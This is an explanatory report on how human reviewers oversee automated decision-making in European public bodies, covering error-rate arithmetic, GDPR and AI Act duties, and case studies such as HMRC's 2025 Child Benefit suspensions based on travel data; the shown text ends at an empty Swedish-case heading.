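# Automated decisions in European public administration and when human oversight works

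## Automated decisions in public bodies and the people who check them

Public authorities in Europe use software to grant and refuse benefits, pick claimants for fraud checks, sort jobseekers, rate how dangerous a suspect or prisoner is, and screen travellers. An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes a decision about a person or contributes to one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the term just as broadly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), to cover programs that follow fixed rules as well as artificial intelligence.

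Authorities that use such systems usually say that a human stays in control. They generally mean a reviewer, an official who can accept or change the system's output in an individual case. How much protection a reviewer gives depends on what the software does, when the reviewer gets involved, and how often the reviewer is right when the software is wrong.

### How the software reaches an output

In Denmark, full social welfare depends on a threshold of 225 working hours in the previous year. A rule-based system adds up the hours in the register, compares the sum with 225, and sets the benefit accordingly. The same inputs always give the same output, and anyone with the file can retrace the steps by hand. Mistakes come from wrong data or from errors in translating the law into code, and a coding error is repeated in every case it affects. *The algorithmic administration*, an explainer from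 the Berlin-based campaign organisation AlgorithmWatch, reports that this happened in Denmark, where a software error cut many people's benefits and municipalities had to check every case manually, at 30 minutes to three hours each.

Some authorities deliberately use only rule-based automation. Finland's KEHA Centre tells users of its employment services, in *Instructions and support*, that it programs its automated decisions only from rules in the law or derived from it, and does not use probabilistic reasoning. The Finnish transport agency Traficom also does not use AI that learns in its automated decisions, and it refers any matter that needs individual assessment to an official.

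A statistical model works differently, because nobody writes down the steps from the facts to the result. To select welfare claimants for fraud checks, for example, developers collect old files that show whether inspectors found a wrong payment. A program then estimates how strongly each recorded trait (income, family situation, changes of address) was associated with wrong payments. The model combines these estimates into a risk score for each new claimant. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something or have something happen to them. The authority picks a threshold and checks the people who score above it. The French welfare administration used a score of this kind on 13 million households. AlgorithmWatch reports that campaigners obtained its details in November 2023, and that analyses showed it treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer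 people in general as potential fraud risks.

A high score means only that wrong payments were more common among people with similar records. It is not a finding about this claimant. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a legal study of migration systems, Palmiotto (2024) therefore asks whether such a classification can justify a decision about an individual at all.

### Where the human stands

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes human overseers by whether they can influence the initial output. First-degree overseers can, because their judgment helps to form the decision. Second-degree overseers handle appeals, reviews and audits, so they can only correct a decision that already exists. The distinction is useful, but public bodies place people at more than two points in the process, and reviewers are exposed to different errors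 at each point.

The latest point at which an official can check a case is after a complaint. Finland's Legal Register Centre, in *Automated decision-making*, describes decisions issued without human review or approval, in tasks that need no case-by-case consideration or where a human has already done it. A person who receives an automated refusal can ask for an administrative review. Finnish Customs lets software grant some of these requests, but a customs official issues every adverse answer. Such reviews can correct only the errors that people complain about. If a fifth of the wrongly refused people complain, and officials correct four out of five of those cases, review corrects 16% of the wrongful refusals.

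In other systems, the software flags a person and an official investigates. Since 2019 the UK Home Office has looked for sham marriages with a system that rates couples who want to marry as green or red. According to Palmiotto, a red result can bring interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days. She calls this "automated suspicion" and objects to the official term, triage, because it also covers harmless sorting, such as software that hands difficult applications to more experienced caseworkers. Her objection seems right, because a flagged couple goes through the investigation even if the official clears them at the end. The investigator also sees only the people the system flagged, and so cannot notice whom it missed.

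A reviewer may instead receive a recommendation and accept or change it. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), the information system prepares a draft, and an officer verifies it, finalises it and makes the decision. The PRH does not count this as automated decision-making under Finnish law, but the draft does influence the decision. The EDPS warns that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect automated.

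Confirming a machine match is a narrower job. Software compares a face or fingerprint with stored records and reports a candidate, and the official decides whether the two belong to the same person. People do this badly. Green (2021) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that police officers in London believed face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, required at least two people to verify a remote biometric identification. Laux notes that the draft did not explain why two people are better than one, and suggests that the second may guard against the first's bad incentives.

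Finally, people can supervise the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds two layers of oversight to the real-time correction of single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or managers monitor aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Oversight at this level can cover the days or weeks of data needed to compare groups of people, but it usually comes too late to help the person whose case is being decided.

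### Errors, discrimination and overrides

An error here is an output that differs from the decision the law requires on the true facts. This definition is easy enough to apply to a requirement of 225 working hours, but much harder to apply to a judgment about danger or need. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that anyone can establish the true outcome for many of the decisions that humans oversee. A false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant listed for a fraud check. Even software without bugs produces false positives, because it flags people based on their resemblance to other cases.

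Discrimination is separate from error. Article 2, *Concept of discrimination*, of the EU's racial equality directive (2000) defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Other laws apply the same two concepts to sex, disability and other protected traits. The Home Office's marriage system, for instance, counts the age difference between partners as a risk factor. That criterion mentions no ethnic group, but if couples of some origins have larger age gaps on average, more of them will be investigated because of it, and the Home Office would then have to justify it. The directive does not cover differences of treatment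 based on nationality (recital 13).

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output. Three rates describe a reviewer's work, and public debate often mixes them up:

- The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change, whether those outputs were right or wrong.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct.
- The false override rate is the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

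Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that it is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of this tendency, although the reviewers work for the deployer, the body that uses the system. Awareness may do little to reduce the bias. Green cites studies in which it persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system. In a related habit called selective adherence, reviewers follow algorithmic advice more readily when it matches their stereotypes.

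### What an effective reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers propose four conditions that must all hold for a reviewer to reduce the risk that a system creates (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024).

The first is causal power, the power to change the outcome. A mere observer lacks it, and so does a person who has only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, a British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

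Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough to meet the purpose of the oversight. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. In a benefits office, the reviewer would normally need the claimant's file and some idea of why the system produced its result.

By self-control Sterz and colleagues mean that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can take this away. So can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. (The EDPS restates this condition as "agency", being able to override when appropriate, which blurs it with causal power. The original version concerns the reviewer's own state.)

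The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer must want to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone's interests. Reviewers can fail this condition through ill will, but workplace pressure is probably a more common cause. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS judges that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but that management targets for volume diverted them from checking. Sterz and colleagues add that an official who must file a report after every override may let an output stand even when he believes it is wrong.

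All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. For the European cases that follow, we ask whether the reviewer could change the result, whether she had the information to see that it was wrong, whether she was in a fit state to act, and whether her employer gave her reason to.

Green raises a serious objection to putting much weight on such lists: many policies already give reviewers the power to override, and most evidence shows no better outcomes from it. This is consistent with the account by Sterz and colleagues, in which power is one of four conditions, but it counts against any authority that cites the override button as its safeguard. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides evidence on the other side. It studied American call workers who used a risk score to help decide which child-welfare reports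 to investigate. The system sometimes computed the score wrongly, but the workers' decisions fitted the correct score, which they had not seen, better than the one on their screens. This was probably because they could also draw on the call itself and on administrative records, whereas many reviewers have no second source of information.

### When review lowers the error rate

For a decision with two possible results, such as grant or refuse, a short formula shows whether review helps. Let e be the system's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Two kinds of error remain after review. Some are system errors that the reviewer missed, a share of e(1−d) of all cases. The others are new errors, which arise when the reviewer changes a right output, a share of (1−e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

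e(1−d) + (1−e)f

Suppose an automated system gets 10% of cases wrong, and reviewers correct 30% of its wrong decisions but wrongly change 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 are wrong at the start. Reviewers correct 30 of these, leaving 70, but they also make 45 of the 900 right decisions wrong. Review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 115, or 11.5%. This happens even though reviewers correct wrong decisions at six times the rate at which they spoil right ones, because the system makes nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones.

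Subtracting the new error rate from the old one gives the general condition. Review helps only if

e·d > (1−e)·f

If the system's error rate e is 10%, d has to be more than nine times f for review to do better than no review. At a false override rate of 5%, reviewers would need to catch over 45% of the errors. If the system errs in only 1% of cases, d has to be more than 99 times f. A more accurate system is thus harder for reviewers to improve on. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias also becomes especially likely when a system works reliably, since it is then rational for reviewers to turn their attention elsewhere.

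Authorities like to cite the override rate as proof that their staff think for themselves. It equals e·d + (1−e)·f, the sum of the useful and the harmful changes, and so it cannot tell them apart. In the example it is 7.5%. Very different reviewers would produce the same figure with the same system:

| Reviewer's behaviour | d | f | Override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
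| Changes only wrong outputs | 75% | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Changes outputs at random | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 16% |
| Changes only right outputs | 0% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 17.5% |

A very low override rate is just as ambiguous, because it can result from an excellent system or from a reviewer who never opens the file. To tell these apart, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong, and estimating d and f requires deliberate testing.

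Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not help either. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the reviewer's task as signal detection, a framework psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise. It separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from the readiness to call something an error. Greater readiness alone raises both d and f. Raising d without a matching rise in f requires greater ability, which can come from better information, more time or relevant expertise.

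The formula does not account for decisions with three or more possible results, where a reviewer can replace one wrong output with another. It also gives every error the same weight, although a family that wrongly loses its income suffers more than an authority that wrongly pays one month's benefit. And an average can hide differences in how much each group benefits from review. For example, a system might err in 10% of cases in each of two equally large groups, while reviewers have a false override rate of 1% in both and catch half of the errors in the first group but only a tenth in the second. Review would then lower the overall error rate from 10% to 7.9%, but the rate would be 5.9% in the first group and 9.9% in the second, a gap that the software alone would not produce.

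## What European law asks of the human reviewer

Two EU laws set rules for the reviewer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes without real human involvement, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses a statistical model. The AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, even where an official signs every decision, but these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

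### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22(1) GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* Police forces work under a separate directive with a parallel rule.

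The prohibition does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, which requires more than a signature. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, wrote in its guidelines that nobody can avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The Dutch regulator cites both passages in the consultation draft of its guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Its letter to the Dutch tax administration, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), gives a more precise test, under which intervention is meaningful if a human's assessment, instead of the computer's, determines the consequences. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders that assessment, the decision may still count as solely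 automated.

The human must also review the case before the decision has consequences. The Dutch regulator rejects the view that profiling is lawful as long as someone looks at the case after the decision. A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if the only human involved is an official who handles complaints about it.

Selection for a check is a harder case because it does not yet decide anything. In the Dutch regulator's view, some extra effort or a light routine check does not normally affect a taxpayer significantly. The effect quickly becomes significant if an office stores the flag, shares it with other bodies, or keeps selecting the same people. The regulator gives the example of chronically ill people with high care costs and a low income. In a case the Amsterdam court of appeal decided in 2023, software had selected a woman's tax return because officials had corrected an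 earlier one and her deductions for care and transport were high for her income. Criteria like these make a taxpayer more likely to be selected again after a correction.

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Public bodies can rarely rely on contract or consent, so they nearly always need a law that authorises the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

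Article 22(3) of the GDPR grants the right to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision, but only where the authority relies on contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, people have to look for the right to human intervention in that law. Recital 71 lists human intervention among the safeguards for every case, but a recital only helps to interpret the binding articles. Dutch law, for example, permits public bodies to automate decisions, but the regulator objects that it wrongly passes the duty to create safeguards on to those bodies. Someone must therefore check, for each process, whether general administrative law protects people well enough.

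### Staff who nearly always follow a score

An official may make every decision and still contribute no judgment beyond the score. The leading judgment on this point is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

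The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depended heavily on the referring court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

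The ruling concerned an agency and a separate lender, so whether it covers a public office that uses its own score is open to interpretation. The gap is smaller inside a single office, which holds both the score and the means to explain it, but the argument from actual practice still applies. The Dutch government reads the judgment broadly in a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament. On that reading, a decision that depends mainly on an automated probability falls under Article 22 even if a human formally makes it.

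An agency whose staff nearly always follow a score would be wise to assume the same. It also needs to check what happens to people with bad scores, because the overall override rate can be misleading. Suppose an office handles 1,000 applications and the software gives 100 of them a bad score. Staff change 50 outputs, but 48 changes turn a good score into a refusal and only two approve an applicant with a bad score. The office can report an override rate of 5%, yet 98 of the 100 applicants with bad scores are refused.

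Even if officials follow the score in 98 out of 100 cases, this does not show whether they assess the cases themselves, since the scores may be right. The office would have to show that its officials reach their conclusions from the file. If it cannot, it needs a law that authorises the automated decision and protects the people concerned. Telling staff to override the scores more often would improve the figure without giving anyone a proper assessment.

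In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The EDPB (2026) and the EDPS issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 11 February 2026. The proposal is separate from the law that postponed parts of the AI Act. The present Article 22 stays in force unless Parliament and the Council adopt a new one. The change would affect public authorities less than companies, since authorities rarely rely on contracts.

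### Two national approaches

Finnish law allows some decisions to be made without a human reviewer. Under a chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act in force since May 2023, an authority may automate a decision only if nobody still has to judge the individual case. The authority must use rules written in advance and offer an administrative review. Related legislation requires it to document and test the rules, monitor their quality, and formally approve the process before using it.

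Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. It sent some teachers to distant provinces and gave the posts they had wanted to lower-ranked colleagues. In judgments of 2019 (nos. 2270 and 8472), the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that authorities may use algorithms on three conditions. The authority must be able to explain how the algorithm works, it must prevent discrimination, and the algorithm must not be the sole basis of the decision. Under the last condition, which the court derived partly from Article 22, a human must contribute to the decision and be able to check, confirm or refute the result. The Italian code on public contracts of 2023 now contains all three conditions.

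Finland relies on the officials who write the rules and those who handle complaints. Its approach works as long as the authority correctly identifies the matters that need no judgment and people who receive a wrong decision complain. Italy requires a human contribution in the decision process itself. This would have offered little protection in the teachers' case, because an official could hardly have refuted an assignment when nobody could say how the algorithm had produced it. The Council of State treated this obscurity as a defect in its own right, and that may be the more useful part of the case law for a reviewer.

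### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III includes software that authorities use to assess entitlement to public benefits, and various police, migration and biometric uses. Software that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act, so Denmark's calculation of 225 working hours falls under the GDPR alone.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some of the necessary measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The person who oversees the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

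Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the task. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The article does not mention how much time officials should have to review each case. A provider can install an override button, but only the deployer controls how many cases each official has to finish in a day, and the Act covers this at best under the word "support".

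When a system identifies people remotely by their face or another bodily trait, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check catches more errors if it is independent of the first. If each verifier wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, two independent verifiers will both confirm only 9% of them, but the figure stays at 30% if the second always agrees with the first. The EDPS describes both parallel assessment, in which neither official knows the other's answer, and sequential review, in which one official reviews what the other has decided. Sequential review leaves time for reflection but exposes the second official to the first one's opinion. EU or national law can set the two-person rule aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are the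 areas where public authorities are most likely to use such systems. Other law may still require an individual check there, as the CJEU's 2022 judgment on air passenger data does.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them shortly before that date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

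Systems already in use can have longer to comply. Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, older high-risk systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission's Omnibus proposal kept that date. The 2024 text sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the EU's large border and migration databases. A benefits office that already runs a scoring model may therefore have nearly four more years in which only the GDPR governs its reviewers.

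### How to test a review post

The statutes leave "meaningful" and "effective" fairly abstract, but regulators have given more practical guidance. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, builds on its report of September 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the final version of the Dutch regulator's guidance, published in July 2025. An outsider could turn the regulators' criteria into the following tests of a particular reviewer's job.

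| Question | Test | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer know more than the software? | Take some closed files and list which facts she could see that the software had not used, and whether she could contact the person | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens |
| Could she decide without it? | Let her decide some cases before she sees the output, and compare | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS |
| Does she know how it fails? | Ask her for its main inputs, its typical mistakes and its error rate | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens |
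| Does she have time? | Time her on real or synthetic cases, and look for a maximum workload per shift | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS |
| May she say no? | Look for the power to override in her job description, and for a procedure to halt the whole system without reprisal | EDPS |
| Is it harder to disagree than to agree? | Compare the steps and explanations that each requires, and ask what happened to colleagues who overrode the system | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens |
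| Does she catch errors? | Insert wrong outputs and count how many she corrects | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS |
| Does anyone check the cases where she agreed? | Draw a sample of the logs, for example 10%, with favourable and unfavourable results | EDPS |

The first test matters because many errors are obvious to someone with a little context. The Dutch draft describes an algorithm that flags an unusually high amount as fraud when a person would see that a comma was misplaced. Another algorithm produces a wrong result from an empty address field, when the address is missing because it is protected. A reviewer who sees only "risk: 0.5" can catch neither mistake. Colour can matter too, since a score shown in red may suggest that someone has already committed fraud.

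Training belongs with the third test. The Dutch regulator cites an Austrian ruling in the litigation over jobseeker scoring that requires an authority to train and instruct its staff not to adopt the algorithm's results uncritically. The EDPS wants training to include real cases of system failure, because research suggests that direct experience of failures reduces automation bias.

Some of these measures can work against each other. The EDPS wants authorities to record and analyse every override, but the Dutch regulator warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm. The EDPS also recommends sampling both overrides and decisions where the reviewer agreed with the algorithm. This reduces the problem, especially if reviewers have to explain mistaken agreements as well as mistaken overrides.

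The test with planted errors is the most informative of the eight because it estimates the detection rate directly, while the others check whether the conditions for good review exist. To measure the false override rate as well, the office must include outputs it knows to be right. Neither regulator requires the exercise. The EDPS offers its checklist to EU institutions for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance test, and the Dutch regulator calls its guidance a tool.

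### Whether anyone has to prove that review works

The main weakness of the European rules is that they describe what a reviewer must be allowed and equipped to do, but set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and do not expressly require anyone to measure that share. Under the AI Act, a provider must declare how accurate its system is, but nobody has to state how accurate the system and the reviewer are together. If an authority appointed trained officials with full power to override the system, and knew they missed every error, it could still reasonably argue that it had complied with Article 26(2). Green's objection to human oversight policies, that the power to override has mostly not improved outcomes, applies to this kind of rule.

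Under Article 5(2) GDPR, an authority must be able to demonstrate that it complies. If it relies on human intervention to stay outside Article 22, it must therefore show that the intervention is meaningful. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment for risky processing, and the AI Act requires logs, monitoring, competent staff and, for many public deployers, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. These duties produce only some of the evidence needed to judge whether human review works, because a log records that a reviewer agreed with an output but not whether the output was right.

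In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the country's tax administration about the software it uses to select tax returns and taxpayers for closer attention. The authority counted more than 100 such tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The administration reported human intervention for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and did not know for a few. It had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10%. Only a small number used machine learning to set or weigh their criteria, so the AI Act may not apply to most of them.

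The regulator needed only to find that the administration could not show that its reviewers' work was meaningful, one of three concerns that the government acknowledged in a response published by the Eerste Kamer (2025). The duty to demonstrate compliance gave the regulator leverage, because it did not have to prove that reviewers were missing errors. But the GDPR had applied for almost seven years by then, and the gaps in the documentation came to light because a regulator asked about them.

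In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, welcomed the tax administration's plan to test all its tools but questioned the definition of meaningful intervention. The administration had concentrated on whether an official can judge if the software was right to select a case. In the annex, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the regulator added that the official must also be competent to take the final decision, have all the relevant data, be able to consider individual circumstances, and be able to change the result.

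The regulator's definition is better, because a tax return can deserve a check and still end in a wrong assessment. But it too describes the reviewer's position without addressing how often she is right. The administration intends to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and then repair the defects it finds.

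## Decisions issued before anyone looks

The right to human intervention often helps only after a decision has taken effect, such as when a family has lost a payment or a child has been given a place at the wrong school. An official opens the file because somebody objected, so the authority depends on the people it has wronged to find its mistakes.

In autumn 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped Child Benefit for about 23,800 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money.

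### Child Benefit and the missing return journeys

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which normally requires claimants to live in the UK. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying people who emigrated years ago. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, describes how HMRC tried to find these people with the Home Office's help.

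HMRC sends the Home Office each claimant's name, date of birth, address and National Insurance number. The Home Office compares these with the passenger details that airlines supply before departure, and returns the claimants who appear to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The records show planned travel, so a family that cancels its holiday at the last minute can still appear to have left. Because the match at first used only flights, a family that flew out and came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border seemed never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that these data could not establish on their own where someone lived.

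HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants and found 4,262 matches. Experienced compliance staff looked for these people in the records of PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax, and removed 527 who seemed to have kept a job in the UK. Simpler checks removed another 79. In the remaining 3,656 cases, HMRC suspended payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It ended payments to anyone who did not reply.

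HMRC found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and considered the pilot a success. But 1,411 of the suspended families, nearly four in ten, were entitled to the benefit, even though experienced staff had checked the payroll records first.

### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, staff working on the scheme decided to move the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and that the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A minister put it more favourably in a written answer published by UK Parliament (2025), saying that HMRC had left the check out "in order to streamline the process". HMRC kept some simpler checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was a Crown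 servant working abroad, but these removed only 5% of the matches.

A cross-government board that reviews data sharing recommended the wider rollout that summer. HMRC did not tell the board about the change, because it considered the check an internal matter. The board therefore relied on the results of a process HMRC had already decided to change.

In another change, made by accident, the Home Office searched the previous five years of travel instead of 12 months. The share of claimants matched looked the same as before, so HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some families came under suspicion for an absence that predated their child's birth. *Calls for inquiry*, from the Northern Ireland news site The Detail, describes a family that had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them about the trip on 15 October 2025.

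HMRC also lengthened the letter it sent to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The new version had 14 pages and more than 70 questions, and HMRC had not tested it on anyone. HMRC believes most of the families received this version.

HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making, because its staff intervened manually before each suspension. They followed guidance and, according to HMRC, took account of circumstances such as a claimant's request for more time. But claimants learned of the enquiry from the letter that announced the suspension, so they could hardly have asked for more time beforehand. Staff may have had the power to let a payment continue, but they usually had little information except the match itself. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked epistemic access. The matching software still counts as an ADM system in the EDPS's broad sense, because it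 contributed to the decision.

### How the error surfaced

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and early September, then increased the pace. The first sign of trouble was a rise in the calls it handled from affected claimants, from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the rise did not prove that anything was wrong. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase.

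Families also went to their MPs and to journalists. In The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025), a woman from Belfast said she had flown to Italy for a short holiday and returned through Dublin. The Home Office had no record of her crossing the land border, and HMRC stopped her payments. The Detail investigated the scheme with the Guardian. Journalists' questions prompted an advice group to ask HMRC whether it was suspending claims based on flight records, which nobody had mentioned at the group's meetings with officials.

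According to a minister's answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2026, in *Child Benefit*), HMRC realised the effect of the missing payroll check in mid-October. This was about two and a half months after the first suspensions, but HMRC kept opening enquiries until the end of the month. It opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week of the exercise.

### How many families were entitled

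In January 2026 HMRC told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it had confirmed 17,048 families as eligible, 71% of the total. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* was among the press reports of this figure. HMRC withdrew the figure two months later. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC had mistakenly counted cases that its first checks had removed and for which it never opened an enquiry. The latest count comes from a letter to the committee dated 2 September 2026 from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), which also contains a corrected monthly series.

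| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 | Civil Service World |
| December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Marks |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | about 500 | Beyond the Vote |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | National Audit Office |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | Marks |

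The best estimate is therefore about 14,400, or roughly 61% of the closed cases. The proportion was much higher in Northern Ireland, where 744 of 826 families were entitled.

Even the final count only records HMRC's conclusions, some of which may be wrong. From late October, HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so it may have accepted some who did not. It also ended payments to families who did not respond, some of whom may have lived in the UK all along. The number of ineligible claimants fell by about 300 between March and July as people asked HMRC to reconsider. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

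The missing payroll check, which has received most of the blame, explains only part of the damage. When HMRC ran a simplified version of the check on the 14,400 suspended families, it reinstated 5,327 of them (37%). The other 9,000 or so had no employment record that would have cleared them, perhaps because they were self-employed or not working, and HMRC would probably have suspended them even with the check in place. HMRC hurt these families by stopping their money before asking questions, as it had already done in the pilot.

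### What HMRC changed

In late October and November 2025, HMRC apologised, gave families four more weeks to reply, and set up a dedicated team to answer their calls. By mid-November it had completed about three quarters of the eligible cases, and it backdated the payments. It also offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200, an average of about £63.

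When HMRC resumed the exercise in March 2026, it moved the payroll check back to the start and added sea and rail journeys to the data. It excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and cases in which the child was born after the absence. The most important change is that families now have a month to answer before HMRC suspends anything, and then another month before it makes a final decision.

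HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of these claimants ineligible and the rest still entitled. The ineligible share may rise, because eligible families tend to finish first. In the first rollout, HMRC had found claimants ineligible in only 8% of the cases closed by December, but in 39% of those closed by July. Most families who are mistakenly matched now have to fill in a form instead of losing several weeks' income.

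HMRC has used the travel data to find people who should not be receiving the benefit, and it estimates that the first rollout protected about £60 million. But it could have found the same people while continuing payments for the first month. This would have cost an extra month's benefit for those who turned out to be ineligible, which is a little under £120 for a family with one child at the current rate of £27.05 a week.

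### Missing letters in Sweden

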